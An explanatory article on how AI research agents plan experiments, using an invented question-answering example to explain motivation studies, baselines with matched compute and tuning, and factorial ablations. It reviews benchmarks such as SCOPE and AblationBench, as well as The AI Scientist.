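# How AI agents design experiments, and why working code is not a validated idea

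## What an experiment has to show, and what research agents do

A research agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps, using tools such as a code runner, to carry out part or all of a research project. Given a broad subject, it can propose an idea, write and run a program to test it, plot the results and write a paper about them. Computer scientists have tried to automate parts of research since at least the 1970s, when they wrote programs to work out chemical structures and find mathematical proofs. Later systems predicted the shapes of proteins, but each of these programs did one narrow job. The first single systems to cover every step from idea to manuscript appeared around 2024 and were built on large language models.

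Most such agents do research in machine learning, because its experiments usually run entirely on a computer and don't need a laboratory. Claims in machine learning also rest far more on experiments than on theory. A researcher can seldom prove that a new method beats an old one, and has to build it, measure it and argue from the measurements. Choosing what to measure, and what to compare it against, takes a different skill from programming, and an agent may have one without the other.

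### How a paper supports a claim

A typical empirical paper in machine learning proposes a change to an existing system and claims that the change helps. Take a system that answers factual questions by searching a collection of documents and passing what it finds to a language model. An agent adds two components. Component A rewrites each question before the search, so that the search finds better documents. Component B has the language model check its draft answer against the documents and try again if the two disagree. On a test of 1,000 questions the original system gets 700 right and the new one 760, so accuracy rises from 70 to 76 percent. (The example is invented, with round numbers.)

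The agent scores each system by its accuracy, which is the metric here. The original system is the baseline, an existing or simpler method that a researcher compares a new one against. The 1,000 questions are a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Running both systems on it is a benchmark comparison, which tests a new method and its baselines on the same tasks with the same metric. This comparison produces the headline number, but from that number alone a reader can conclude only that one run of one program scored higher than one run of another.

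A careful paper therefore also includes a motivation study before the comparison. This is a small experiment showing that the problem a method addresses exists and has the cause the method assumes. For component A, the agent could count how many of the 300 questions the original system got wrong were cases where the search missed the right document. If there were 200, A addresses a real problem. If the search nearly always found the right document and the language model misread it, A addresses a problem the system does not have, and any gain must come from something else.

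The next step after the comparison is an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. Here the agent would run the system with A alone and with B alone, and compare both scores with 70 and 76.

All of these runs involve chance. Training a network usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order, and a language model often picks its words partly at random. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run. Repeating a run with other seeds shows how much the result varies by chance alone.

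An experimental plan lists the experiments meant to support a claim, with the datasets, baselines, metrics and number of runs for each. Much of the skill in writing one is spotting confounds. A confound is a difference between two conditions, other than the one under study, that could explain the result.

### Where six points can come from

The agent claims that A and B make the system better at answering questions, but at least six other explanations fit the same two numbers.

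The new system may score higher only because it uses more compute. Component B calls the language model a second time on many questions, and perhaps any system that gets a second attempt would reach 76. To test this, the agent has to give the baseline the same amount of compute, for instance by sampling several answers to each question and keeping the most common one.

Tuning can produce the same illusion. Every system of this kind has settings to choose, such as how many documents to retrieve or how to word the instructions to the model. If the agent tried forty combinations for the new system and left the baseline on its defaults, part of the six-point difference may come from the tuning.

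Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the method before the test. It can happen without any intent to cheat. The document collection might contain a web page that lists the benchmark's questions with their answers, and the rewritten searches might find it. Or the agent might look at which test questions failed, adjust component A until they pass, and report the score on those same questions.

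An improvement can also come from a lucky seed. Suppose the original system scores anywhere from 68 to 75 when run with ten different seeds. One run of the original at 70 and one run of the modified system at 76 are then poor evidence of a difference, since changing the seed alone can raise the original's score from 70 to 75.

An easy benchmark is a subtler problem, because the gain may be real. If most of the questions share words with the passages that answer them, a plain keyword search might score 77. The improvement would then have little bearing on the harder questions people want answered, and a claim that included them would be too broad.

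Finally, only one component may matter. If A alone scores 76, B contributes nothing on this test, and everyone who adopts the method runs a second model call unnecessarily. B might even lower the score by one point after A raises it by seven.

Under each of these explanations, the program runs without an error and the results file contains 76. This is why we need to distinguish implementation from validation. Implementation is turning an idea into code that runs and produces a result. Validation is producing evidence that supports a claim about the idea and rules out the main rival explanations. The agent in the example has finished the implementation but has barely begun the validation.

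Agents have so far been much better at implementation, probably in part because of the feedback they get. A broken program stops and prints an error message, often with the line number, which the agent can use to try again, but no message appears when a baseline has had too little tuning. Progress has been quick where success is easy to check. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems reproduced published results about 20 percent of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later they had saturated the benchmark that measures this.

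*Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that write scholarly papers, argues that the worst errors occur when a manuscript claims more than the available verifier can support. A verifier is whatever can catch a false claim. In formal mathematics it is a proof checker, and the agent works inside it. For a claim about measured performance, the system must at least tie what it writes to code that it has run and can run again. The survey also warns against relying on criticism by a second model, which can notice that a claim looks unsupported but cannot establish from the text alone that the experiment ran correctly or that the statistics are valid. When such criticism is treated as verification, the prose usually improves but the result stays the same.

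### The AI Scientist

The best-known attempt to automate the whole research loop is The AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built with researchers at the University of British Columbia, Oxford and the Vector Institute. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The user names a field, and the system builds an archive of ideas within it, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. The system searches the literature and discards ideas too close to existing work. It then writes and runs the experiments, keeps notes on the results in a kind of laboratory journal, and turns the notes and plots into a conference-style paper. Finally, an "Automated Reviewer", a language model prompted to review a paper as a referee would, scores the paper.

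Sakana AI's system has two modes. In the template-based mode, which the company released first, a person supplies working code for a simple experiment, such as training a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system plans up to five experiments and carries them out in order by editing that code. When a run crashes, a coding assistant gets the error message and the faulty code and can try up to four times to fix it.

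In the template-free mode the system writes its own starting code, and the work goes through four stages:

| Stage | Purpose | When it ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preliminary investigation | See whether the idea is workable at all | A basic prototype runs |
| Tuning | Find good settings | Training settles down and the code runs on at least two datasets |
| Research agenda | Run the main experiments | The compute budget runs out |
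| Ablations | Measure what each part contributes | The compute budget runs out |

Within each stage, the system searches a tree of attempts. Every node holds one version of the experiment, with its script, results and plots. If the script crashes, or if a model that can read images finds problems in the plots, the system marks the node as buggy and may come back later to fix it. Otherwise, it tends to pick the most promising node and refine it. A language model judges which node is most promising from the scores, training curves and plots. The best node of one stage becomes the starting point of the next. Some nodes only repeat an experiment with different random seeds, so that the paper can give a mean and a standard deviation. A full run takes from several hours to more than fifteen.

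The system runs ablations and repeats experiments with different seeds, so in outline its procedure looks like validation. But the right-hand column of the table shows that each stage ends because code runs, training has settled or the budget has run out. None ends because the system has excluded a rival explanation. A second model comments on the code, but a script can still count as free of bugs if it runs cleanly, draws tidy plots and compares the new method with a neglected baseline. None of the four stages is a motivation study, which would test whether the problem has the cause that the method assumes. The preliminary investigation tests only whether the method can work.

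### The workshop test

With the organisers' consent, Yamada and colleagues submitted three manuscripts produced by the template-free version to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop's theme was the limitations of deep learning, including ideas that had failed to work. Referees knew that some of the 43 papers under review came from an AI system, but not which ones. One manuscript got scores of 6, 7 and 6, an average of 6.33, which was above the average threshold for acceptance. The other two fell short. The team withdrew the successful paper, as it had decided in advance to do with any that passed. The organisers said they would very probably have accepted it.

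This was the first time a paper written entirely by an AI system had passed peer review. It showed that an agent can take an idea all the way to a manuscript that referees, reading blind, find acceptable. But the bar was modest, since the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions, compared with 32 percent for the main conference. After reviewing its three papers, the team itself judged none of them good enough for the main conference. Three papers are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With one success in three, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 91 percent.

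The selection matters more than the sample size for the distinction between implementation and validation. People picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Yamada and colleagues correctly point out that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others and at greater total cost. Nobody edited the text. But the system did not itself pick out the papers whose code did what the text described, and its developers list incorrect implementations and a lack of methodological rigour among its common failures.

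The successful paper also reported a negative result, which suited the workshop. It therefore offers no example of an agent showing that a new idea works. (Negative results have rival explanations of their own, a bug or poor tuning being the obvious ones.)

The models behind those papers are now well out of date, and the same team found that paper quality, as judged by the Automated Reviewer, rose steadily with the release date of the underlying model. That trend is believable, but the reviewer is lenient. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its hit rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66 percent, the same as for human referees in an earlier experiment at another conference. However, it accepted 52 percent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 percent for the human referees.

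### How much research agents already do

Leading AI companies now use agents to build their next models, so weak validation can mislead people beyond the readers of workshop papers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that companies report several measures, including how much of their research and development AI performs. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26 percent of that work at the company in August 2026, under human supervision. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published by KSL, adds that the share, measured on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, had been 1 percent in March. It also says that AI collaborated with people on more than 90 percent of the research and that Claude did none of it fully autonomously. About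 30,000 agents were active on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

A team from METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is unclear how far the speed-up extends to work where somebody first has to decide what would count as an answer.

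## Planning motivation studies and benchmark comparisons

Planning an experiment means deciding what would count as an answer. Language models readily produce plans, usually with the right headings, such as a main comparison, ablations and further analysis. Filling in those sections is harder. The order of the choices also matters, because an agent that picks its dataset before it has a clear claim tends to claim whatever the dataset can show.

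### From a claim to a test it could fail

In the running example, the agent claims that components A and B make the system better at answering questions. This is too vague to test because it doesn't specify which questions, what the system is compared with, or why it would improve. A testable claim for component A is that, on factual questions whose answers are in the collection, rewriting the question makes the search find the right document more often, and that this raises accuracy by more than the original system would gain from the same compute and tuning. Component B needs a separate claim about draft answers that contradict the documents.

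The longer claim would fail if the search already finds the right documents, if the rewritten questions don't find more of them, or if the original system catches up when given the same resources. The agent should write these down as refuting results before it runs anything, with numbers where it can, such as a gain of less than two points over the original system with those resources. *EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system with a similar rule, in which each hypothesis must come with a mechanism, a measurable prediction and an observation that would count against it.

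Choosing the threshold takes judgment. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six current models read recent papers on language processing, propose small experiments and set a pass threshold for each one before it ran. On one paper, four agents tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Three set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed. The fourth set it at 8 and failed, although the models that reviewed the experiments read all four results as support. Across the study, the reviewers found the evidence informative in half of the sound experiments that failed, mostly as evidence against the hypothesis, and inconclusive in a fifth of the sound experiments that passed. A plan should therefore give a reason for its threshold, such as the smallest gain that would justify the extra resources needed to run A and B.

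### Checking the cause of the errors

The motivation study comes next, because it is cheap and can end a project early. The agent should run it on a separate set of development questions, to avoid leakage from the test questions. Suppose the original system also gets 300 of 1,000 development questions wrong, and in 200 of those the search missed the right document. (All figures for the example are again invented.)

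That count proves little until the agent also checks the 700 questions the system got right. If the search missed the document for 450 of those too, and the language model answered from memory, then misses are about as common among right answers (64 percent) as among wrong ones (67 percent) and probably don't explain the errors. If the search missed for only 70, the case for component A is much stronger.

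A more direct test is to fix the supposed cause by hand and see whether the errors go away. The agent gives the language model the right document for each of the 200 questions and counts the correct answers. If 140 are correct, a perfect search would raise accuracy from 70 to about 84 percent, so A has plenty of room to help. If only 30 are correct, a perfect search would add about three points, and A could not explain a gain of six.

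The agent can also run the search on the rewritten questions without generating answers. Suppose this retrieves 90 of the 200 missing documents and loses none that the original search found. If the model again answers 70 percent of those 90 questions correctly, A should add 63 correct answers, or 6.3 points. This gives the agent a prediction for the main experiment based on A's mechanism. A gain of 15 points would be nearly as suspicious as no gain, because better retrieval could not have produced it.

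Component B acts mainly on the other 100 errors, where the search succeeded but the model still answered wrongly. The agent should count how many of these drafts contradict the document. It should also count false alarms, because even a 10 percent false-alarm rate would send 70 of the 700 correct drafts back for a second attempt.

### A baseline with equal compute and tuning

The original system calls the language model once per question. The new one calls it three times, to rewrite the question, draft an answer and check the draft. If it retries 300 of 1,000 questions with one extra call each, it averages 3.3 calls per question. The original system can match this by voting over four sampled answers per question, which gives it slightly more compute than the new one. Calls differ in length, so a careful agent would match the number of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes)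 instead. This control often matters. Kanke cites 2026 work by Tran and Kiela in which a single agent often matched or beat teams of agents once both had the same total computation.

The baseline also needs as many tuning attempts as the new system, with the same development questions and the same rule for choosing among them. The agent should give a single baseline both the extra compute and the extra tuning. If it tests them in separate baselines, the new system might beat each one and still lose to a baseline that has both.

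Tuning also takes up most of the budget. Trying forty settings on 1,000 development questions takes 132,000 model calls for the new system and 160,000 for the baseline, while one final comparison on the test questions takes 7,300. An agent that budgets only for the final comparison will run short, and the baseline's tuning is the easiest thing to drop. Trying ten settings for each system would be better than leaving the baseline untuned.

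Against the rivals that concern this comparison, the plan now looks like this:

| Rival explanation | Comparison | Result that counts against the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More compute or more tuning | New system against the strengthened original | The gap falls below two points |
| Easy benchmark | New system against plain keyword search with the same language model | Keyword search does about as well |
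| Data leakage | Both systems again, with pages that list the benchmark's answers removed from the collection | The gain shrinks or disappears |
| Gain not due to better search | Share of questions for which each search finds the right document | Accuracy rises but this share does not |

Running A and B separately belongs to the ablations, and the number of repeated runs needs a calculation of its own.

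### Choosing datasets, baselines and metrics

The claim narrows these choices. Testing component A requires a benchmark that records which document answers each question, because otherwise nobody can measure whether the search improved. Some questions should be worded differently from the passages that answer them, or rewriting cannot improve the search. The last row of the table also needs a measure of the search that is separate from accuracy.

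The usual shortcut is to copy the choices of earlier papers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AgentExpt*, linked 108,825 papers from ten leading AI conferences to the baselines and datasets they used, and found that in recent years more than 70 percent of the baselines had already appeared in earlier years. Reuse makes results comparable, but *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) says that earlier use alone does not justify a metric, and that researchers must explain why it suits their study. It also recommends including a baseline that uses no language model where possible. In the example, a plain keyword search comes close to such a baseline.

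### The SCOPE benchmark

In *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models write such plans. Their benchmark, SCOPE, contains 300 papers in 19 research areas from three leading machine-learning conferences. They started with more than 5,200 papers and ranked them by how often programmers had starred or copied the accompanying code on GitHub, a site for sharing software. For each paper, a model gets the research questions, the related work, any constraints such as memory limits, and a description of the method broken into modules. It then has to plan its own experiments without seeing those in the paper.

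A model judge (a language model that scores another model's output) then compares the plan with the published experiments. It uses a rubric of specific criteria to give six scores from 0 to 5, for a maximum total of 30. Three scores cover high-level planning (the main experiments, ablations and further analysis), and three cover low-level configuration (datasets, baselines and metrics). Roughly, a 4 means the plan matches the published one and a 5 means it improves on it.

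A sub-score drops to zero, whatever else is good about it, if the plan makes up a dataset or baseline, uses a metric that makes no sense for the task, or ignores a stated constraint. With simple averaging, a plan could include a made-up dataset and still get a respectable score.

These are the scores without web search:

| Model | Main | Ablation | Analysis | Datasets | Baselines | Metrics | Total |
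| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 3.19 | 3.99 | 4.62 | 2.01 | 2.27 | 2.54 | 18.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.91 | 3.60 | 3.92 | 2.18 | 2.15 | 2.45 | 18.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 2.87 | 3.32 | 3.74 | 1.68 | 1.89 | 2.12 | 15.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2.33 | 2.75 | 3.13 | 1.76 | 1.94 | 2.01 | 13.92 |
| Qwen3-Max | 2.40 | 2.61 | 2.79 | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.86 | 13.05 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.24 | 1.85 | 1.72 | 1.91 | 12.65 |
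| Grok-4 | 2.18 | 2.44 | 2.68 | 1.80 | 1.59 | 1.86 | 12.55 |

The average score across all the models and settings that Liu and colleagues tried was 14.81, and Claude scored highest at 18.62. No model reached 3 out of 5 for datasets, baselines or metrics, with or without search. On average, models scored 2.78 points higher (out of 15) on high-level planning than on low-level configuration.

Web search did not generally improve total scores. Five of the seven models showed no significant change, and GPT-5.2's total fell to 16.77. Its scores for datasets, baselines and metrics rose by 0.14 to 0.21 points each, but its three planning scores fell by 0.48 to 0.82. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the share of plans with a fatal flaw rose from 8 to 14 percent. Products built for long, multi-step searches did somewhat better. Grok DeepSearch scored 15.39, nearly three points above Grok-4, but it too stayed below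 2.4 for each kind of resource.

Newer models have since replaced most of these and are much stronger at some parts of experimental design. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts the same eight research problems, the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor, and the same coding agent to carry out their experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with compute as the best expert on each task (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). However, every task came with its data and scoring script, so the models did not have to choose datasets or metrics, which is where SCOPE found problems.

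### Why concrete choices are harder

A model can work out most types of experiment from the description of the method. If the description lists three modules, the plan needs three ablations, and nearly every paper in the field includes some analysis of settings and resource use. To choose datasets and baselines, the model needs facts that are not in the description, including which ones exist, what each dataset measures, which methods are currently strong, and whether a given baseline runs on a given dataset.

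These facts are also hard to look up. Li and colleagues point out that a dataset can be right in one setting and misleading in another, and that its official description rarely makes clear which. Their recommender therefore also uses later papers' descriptions of how they used a dataset or baseline, along with records of which baselines and datasets have appeared together. A plain web search is more likely to return the official description, which may be part of why search helped so little.

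Newer models seem to have a related weakness when they choose what to work on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by language-model agents with papers human researchers published in the same areas. The agents found it easier to identify the directions a research community works on than to turn them into the concrete approaches its researchers went on to pursue.

But part of SCOPE's gap comes from the scoring. When the judge scores the types of experiment, it treats the names of datasets and baselines as placeholders, so any sensible indoor 3D dataset is accepted. When it scores the datasets themselves, it checks for the ones the paper used and gives only partial credit for reasonable substitutes. A human researcher who had never seen the paper would probably lose points there too.

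### OptED

Liu and colleagues also built a workflow, OptED, to address these weaknesses. It splits planning into stages, each with its own context and tools, so that search results about datasets do not fill the context the model uses to reason about experiments. In the first stage, the model finds datasets and baselines, marks each as selected or excluded, and records why. In the second, it designs the experiments using only what it selected, and in the third, it writes up the plan.

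In the first two stages, the model repeatedly reasons about what to do next, makes one tool call and reads the result, for up to 70 rounds in the first stage and 50 in the second. Its fixed rules include preferring baselines with public code, avoiding benchmarks on which existing methods already score almost perfectly, and changing one thing at a time in an ablation. A checklist at the end of each stage catches omissions.

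Averaged over six models, OptED raised the planning score by 1.6 points and the configuration score by 1.2 compared with plain web search. GPT-5.2 reached the highest total in the study, 20.47. The share of DeepSeek-V3.2's plans with a fatal flaw fell from 14 percent to under 3 percent. Liu and colleagues tested the parts of OptED one at a time on three of the models. The written rules added the least, between 0.2 and 0.7 points, and most of the gain came from separating the stages and working in a loop.

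The improvement is real by SCOPE's measure, but the comparison overstates it. Plain search had lowered GPT-5.2's score, so part of its 3.7-point gain only makes up for that loss. The gain over its score without search is 2.25 points. OptED also uses far more compute than writing a plan in one pass. Liu and colleagues did not compare it with a model that uses the same compute to write several plans and keep the best, which is the control that component B needs in the running example. The workflow also helped planning more than configuration, which slightly widened the gap it was meant to close.

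One case shows the limits of better procedure. For a paper on animating cartoon characters, OptED sensibly excluded a dataset of tai chi videos because it would not test whether the method works on non-human bodies. It also selected seven well-known baselines and gave a reason for each, but they included none of the four published baselines that DeepSeek-V3.2 had missed without OptED.

### How far to trust the scores

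GPT-5.2 was one of the models compared in SCOPE and also the only judge. If it gives higher scores to plans that resemble its own, the ranking is unreliable. It ranked Claude first among the plans written without OptED, so any such bias was too weak to put its own plans first there. But it gave its own plans the highest score under OptED, and adding a second judge from another company would have been an easy way to check for bias.

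To validate the judge, Liu and colleagues had a human expert score plans for 60 of the tasks. Agreement on the six sub-scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.80 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Those would be good results, but the team kept revising the rubric until the judge agreed with the expert, and they report no check on fresh tasks. This is the same mistake as adjusting component A until the failed test questions pass. The judge also remained slightly stricter than the expert on datasets and baselines, so its low scores there probably understate the plans' quality a little.

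The bigger problem is that the published plan counts as the correct answer, even though Liu and colleagues picked the papers for the popularity of their code, which is a poor measure of how rigorous the experiments were. In one case, GPT-5.2's plan for testing a coding agent included the one dataset the paper had used and two others from the same family. The judge gave the plan 3 out of 5 for datasets, although Liu and colleagues describe the additions as well motivated.

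Another paper described a system that generates songs from lyrics. The researchers had trained it on about 100,000 hours of music that nobody outside their group could obtain, and had compared it with products such as Suno v4.5, which came out in 2025. The instructions barred models from proposing any baseline from 2025 or later. Qwen3-Max scored 9 out of 30 on this paper, and it could not have earned some of the points it lost. But any referee would also object that its plan left out the training entirely and evaluated the system as if it already existed.

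An earlier benchmark gives a rough idea of how much an answer key of this kind misses. In *AAAR-1.0* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2024), ten experienced doctoral students read 100 papers, listed the key experiments in each and explained why the researchers had run them. A second expert reviewed every list. Models then read each paper up to the point where the experiments began and proposed experiments of their own. The best score was about 30 out of 100 on F1, which penalises both missing a published experiment and proposing one that was not in the paper.

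Lou and colleagues then asked three experts to review the added experiments for 15 of the papers. The experts judged 22 to 36 percent of these experiments, depending on the model, necessary to support the main claim. The automatic measure had counted all of those as errors. The models are long out of date, but the objection also applies to SCOPE, even though its rubric allows reasonable substitutes and plans that improve on the original.

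The average of 14.81 may also be biased in the other direction. The papers are public and their code is popular, so models may have seen some of the experiments in training, and telling them not to use that knowledge does not remove it. The average is therefore a poor measure of the plans' absolute quality. The fatal flaws are better evidence, because an invented dataset is wrong whatever the published paper did.

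### Agents and pilot experiments

SCOPE has no separate score for motivation studies. The closest is its score for analysis experiments, which mostly examine a method after it works. This may be partly because the answer key comes from published papers, which often leave out the small experiments that came first and so make them hard to test. *What Do We Mean by 'Pilot Study'* (2026) reviewed 904 papers on human-computer interaction that mention pilot studies. It found that the field has no shared definition of a pilot study and that many papers mention one without describing its design or results.

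Little other work tests agents on this step. For surveys and behavioural experiments, *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) replaces the human pilot with simulated participants. In one study, the system flagged 82 structural errors, while Claude Opus 4.6 flagged 34 when simply asked to criticise the design. A $200 pilot with six people produced 103 comments on individual questions. These counts don't show how many of the flagged problems were real.

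Kanke's October 2026 study is the closest test for machine learning. Each agent read one of seven new papers and proposed five small experiments to find out whether a research direction deserved more investment. Separate agents then ran every experiment, each for at most 45 minutes on one processor. Three models audited the experiments and two judged their novelty, and together they rated 194 of the 415 sound, valuable and new. For an agent working alone, proposing and running five experiments cost about $15, so cost is no reason to skip a pilot.

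Sound experiments did not always give informative evidence about the hypothesis. GPT-6 Luna's experiments were sound as often as those of the larger GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 38 percent of Luna's sound experiments were informative, compared with 74 percent of Sol's. The agents also forecast their results no better than a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the proposals. Models produced all these ratings, and there was no human baseline. The experiments started from other people's papers, and only 24 percent of the experiments checked a claim the paper had made. They do not show whether an agent would test the assumed cause of a problem before building its own solution.

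Ren and colleagues build pilots into their agent. It groups its hypotheses into research directions, runs a small experiment for each, and keeps the direction with the best support. They did not measure what this step contributes. In the one run they describe in detail, each pilot used ten news articles, so a single article changes the accuracy by ten percentage points. The full experiment on the chosen hypothesis ran without trouble, but the system's own checks found only afterwards that the hypothesis addressed a different problem from the one the agent had given as its motivation.

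## Planning ablations

Suppose the new system scores 76 and the original 70, and the original stays well behind even with equal compute and tuning. The agent still doesn't know which component produced the gain, so it needs ablations to find out. It can delete a component and run what is left, which is a removal ablation, or swap the component for something simpler that fills the same place, which is a replacement ablation.

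With two components there are four possible versions of the system (the scores are again invented):

| | Without B | With B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without A | 70 | 71 |
| With A | 72 | 76 |

### Why single removals mislead

Most ablations start from the full system and remove one part at a time. If removing only A lowers the score from 76 to 71, and removing only B lowers it from 76 to 72, then A seems to be worth 5 points and B 4. Those add up to 9 points, but the full system beats the baseline by only 6.

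Each figure correctly states what the system would lose without that part. They go wrong only when somebody reads them as shares of the gain. On its own, A adds 2 points to the original and B adds 1. If the two effects simply added up, the full system would score 73. It scores 76, and the difference is the interaction between A and B:

76 − 72 − 71 + 70 = 3

These three points exist only when both components are present. Taking out either one destroys them, so both removals count them in full.

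Some papers instead add the components one at a time, which hides the interaction in another way. Adding A first credits A with 2 points and B with 4. Adding B first credits B with 1 and A with 5. Averaging over both orders gives A 3.5 points and B 2.5, and these do add up to 6. But a reader who saw only the averages would not learn that neither component does much alone.

The interaction also shows that the original explanation was wrong. The motivation study predicted that A would add 6.3 points by finding missing documents, but A alone adds only 2, even though the total gain of 6 is close to the prediction. Perhaps the motivation study gave the language model only the right document, while the running system gives it several documents and the model answers from the wrong one. B could then catch many of these errors, but only because A had found the right document to check against. The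 agent can test this by running A alone and counting how many wrong drafts contradict a document the search found.

An interaction can also be negative. If A alone, B alone and both together all score 76, removing either one from the pair does not change the score. An agent that tested only single removals might conclude that neither matters and delete both, and the score would fall back to 70.

### What a factorial design costs

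A full factorial design runs every combination of components. With two components, these are the four versions in the table. An agent that runs the original, the full system and both single removals already has all four and only has to do the arithmetic. With three components there are eight combinations, and running the original, the full system and each single removal covers five of them.

Testing every combination of *k* components requires 2 to the power *k* versions, which is 32 for five components and 1,024 for ten. With five seeds per version, five components take 160 runs. Testing only the original, the full system and the five versions with one component removed takes 35.

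In the running example, one pass of all four versions over the 1,000 test questions takes about 8,600 model calls, if B sends back the same share of drafts with and without A. Tuning again requires most of the calls, since trying forty settings for each version would take 344,000. But if the agent uses the full system's settings for every version instead, it may underestimate how well the reduced versions can perform. A setting that works well with B may work badly without it, which would make B seem more useful than it is.

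As a quick first check, the agent can add up the losses from the single removals and compare the sum with the total gain. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, some components interact. If they agree, components may still interact, because positive and negative interactions can cancel out. The agent can then remove components in pairs. Testing the full system, every single removal and every pair takes 16 versions for five components and 56 for ten. The agent can reduce the number of versions by testing only pairs with a reason to interact, such as a component that uses another's output. Estimating an interaction combines four noisy scores, while a simple difference combines two, so an interaction needs about twice as many runs per version for the same precision.

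### Replacing a part instead of removing it

Removing B removes both the check against the documents and the second attempts that follow it. To separate their effects, the agent can keep A and replace B with a version that still makes the call that checks each draft, but ignores the verdict and sends back 300 drafts chosen at random. Suppose this version scores 73. Since A alone scores 72 and the full system scores 76, one of B's four points comes from having more attempts and the other three come from picking the right drafts to retry.

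Removing parts of a trained network requires a similar control, because deleting almost any layer does some damage. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tests language models that combine attention layers with state-space layers. When an experiment removes a group of layers, the control removes the same number of layers. Without this comparison, a large drop in performance might only reflect how much of the network was removed. Even with the control, the test measures how much this trained network relies on those layers, and a network trained without them from the start might perform just as well.

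### Whether the component did anything

An ablation also has to compare a system in which the component works with one that is identical except that it lacks the component. This is easy to get wrong. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, Son, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a team of agents that can search a store of past reasoning when a new question arrives. They found that in their early ablations the system wrote to the store but never read from it, so both versions ran without memory.

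On one multiple-choice benchmark, the version with memory appeared to score 37 points higher than the version without it. But the team had corrected the step that extracts the answer letter only in the version with memory. When they applied the same correction to both, the gap shrank to one point. Across eight pairs of runs with 100 questions per version, the final estimated gain was 1.5 points, with a 95 percent interval from −1.1 to 4.6 points.

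That small average doesn't show whether memory helps. Son and colleagues found that the store could return something for only 24 percent of the questions, because the benchmarks consist of unrelated items. Those questions were too few to detect a modest effect. The rest served as a control, since any real difference on them had to come from something other than memory.

A plan can include these checks from the start. Son and colleagues recommend counting how often each component acts and printing the count in the run summary. They also advise comparing the requests that the two versions send, which should differ in exactly one field, and varying which version runs first. In their experiments, the version with memory ran first in all eight pairs. In the running example, B can change the answer only on the questions it sends back, so a gain on the others would be a warning. None of the faults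 they found was visible in the results table, but this is one team's experience with one system, so it does not show how common such faults are.

### AblationBench

Planning ablations for a new method also means choosing which parts to test. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2026) measures how well models do this, using two tasks. The author task uses 83 machine-learning papers from 14 conferences, in which annotators identified 230 experiments explicitly labeled as ablations. A model reads each paper through the end of the method section and proposes up to five ablations.

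The reviewer task uses 350 ICLR submissions from 2023 to 2025 whose referees asked for a missing ablation. The model reads the whole paper and proposes two missing ablations. This is a narrow version of what simulated reviewers do.

Three language models vote on whether a proposal matches. In the author task, the proposal has to target the same part of the method and make a similar kind of change. In the reviewer task, it has to target the same part, but the kind of change matters only if the referee specified it. Abramovich and Chechik shuffled the order of the ablations to reduce bias, and in the author task they also hid which list came from the paper. The vote agreed only moderately with human annotators, scoring 0.51 for the author task and 0.62 for the reviewer task, where 1 is perfect agreement.

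Recall is the share of the listed ablations that a model finds. These are the results when each model answered a single prompt:

| Model | Author task | Reviewer task | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 23% | 38% |
| o3-mini | 46% | 27% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 41% | 32% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34% | 34% | 34% |

The best average, 38 percent, therefore combines a fair result with a poor one. The models' ranking on the reviewer task is also the exact reverse of their ranking on the author task. After reading the models' reasoning on ten papers, Abramovich and Chechik suggest that Claude kept close to the text, which helped it plan ablations for a described method but made it less inventive about what was missing. Llama overlooked details and made broader suggestions, which more often matched a referee's request.

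I would not build much on that explanation, because the pattern fades when the models work as agents.

 

When the three models ran as agents, Claude found 42 percent of the ablations in the author task and 30 percent in the reviewer task, while Llama came last in both.

The agents could open the paper's files, run commands and revise their answers before submitting, but this didn't help overall. For Claude on the author task, a single prompt got an F1 score of 0.40, against 0.32 for the agent, and cost less than half as much. The tools probably added little because a paper fits into one prompt. Neither setup could run experiments, which would give an agent an advantage.

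Models also found removals more easily than modifications, which made up 59 percent of the published ablations. A model only has to recognise an important component to propose removing it, but to propose a modification it also needs a sensible substitute. Choosing one takes the same knowledge of the field that models lacked when they chose datasets and baselines.

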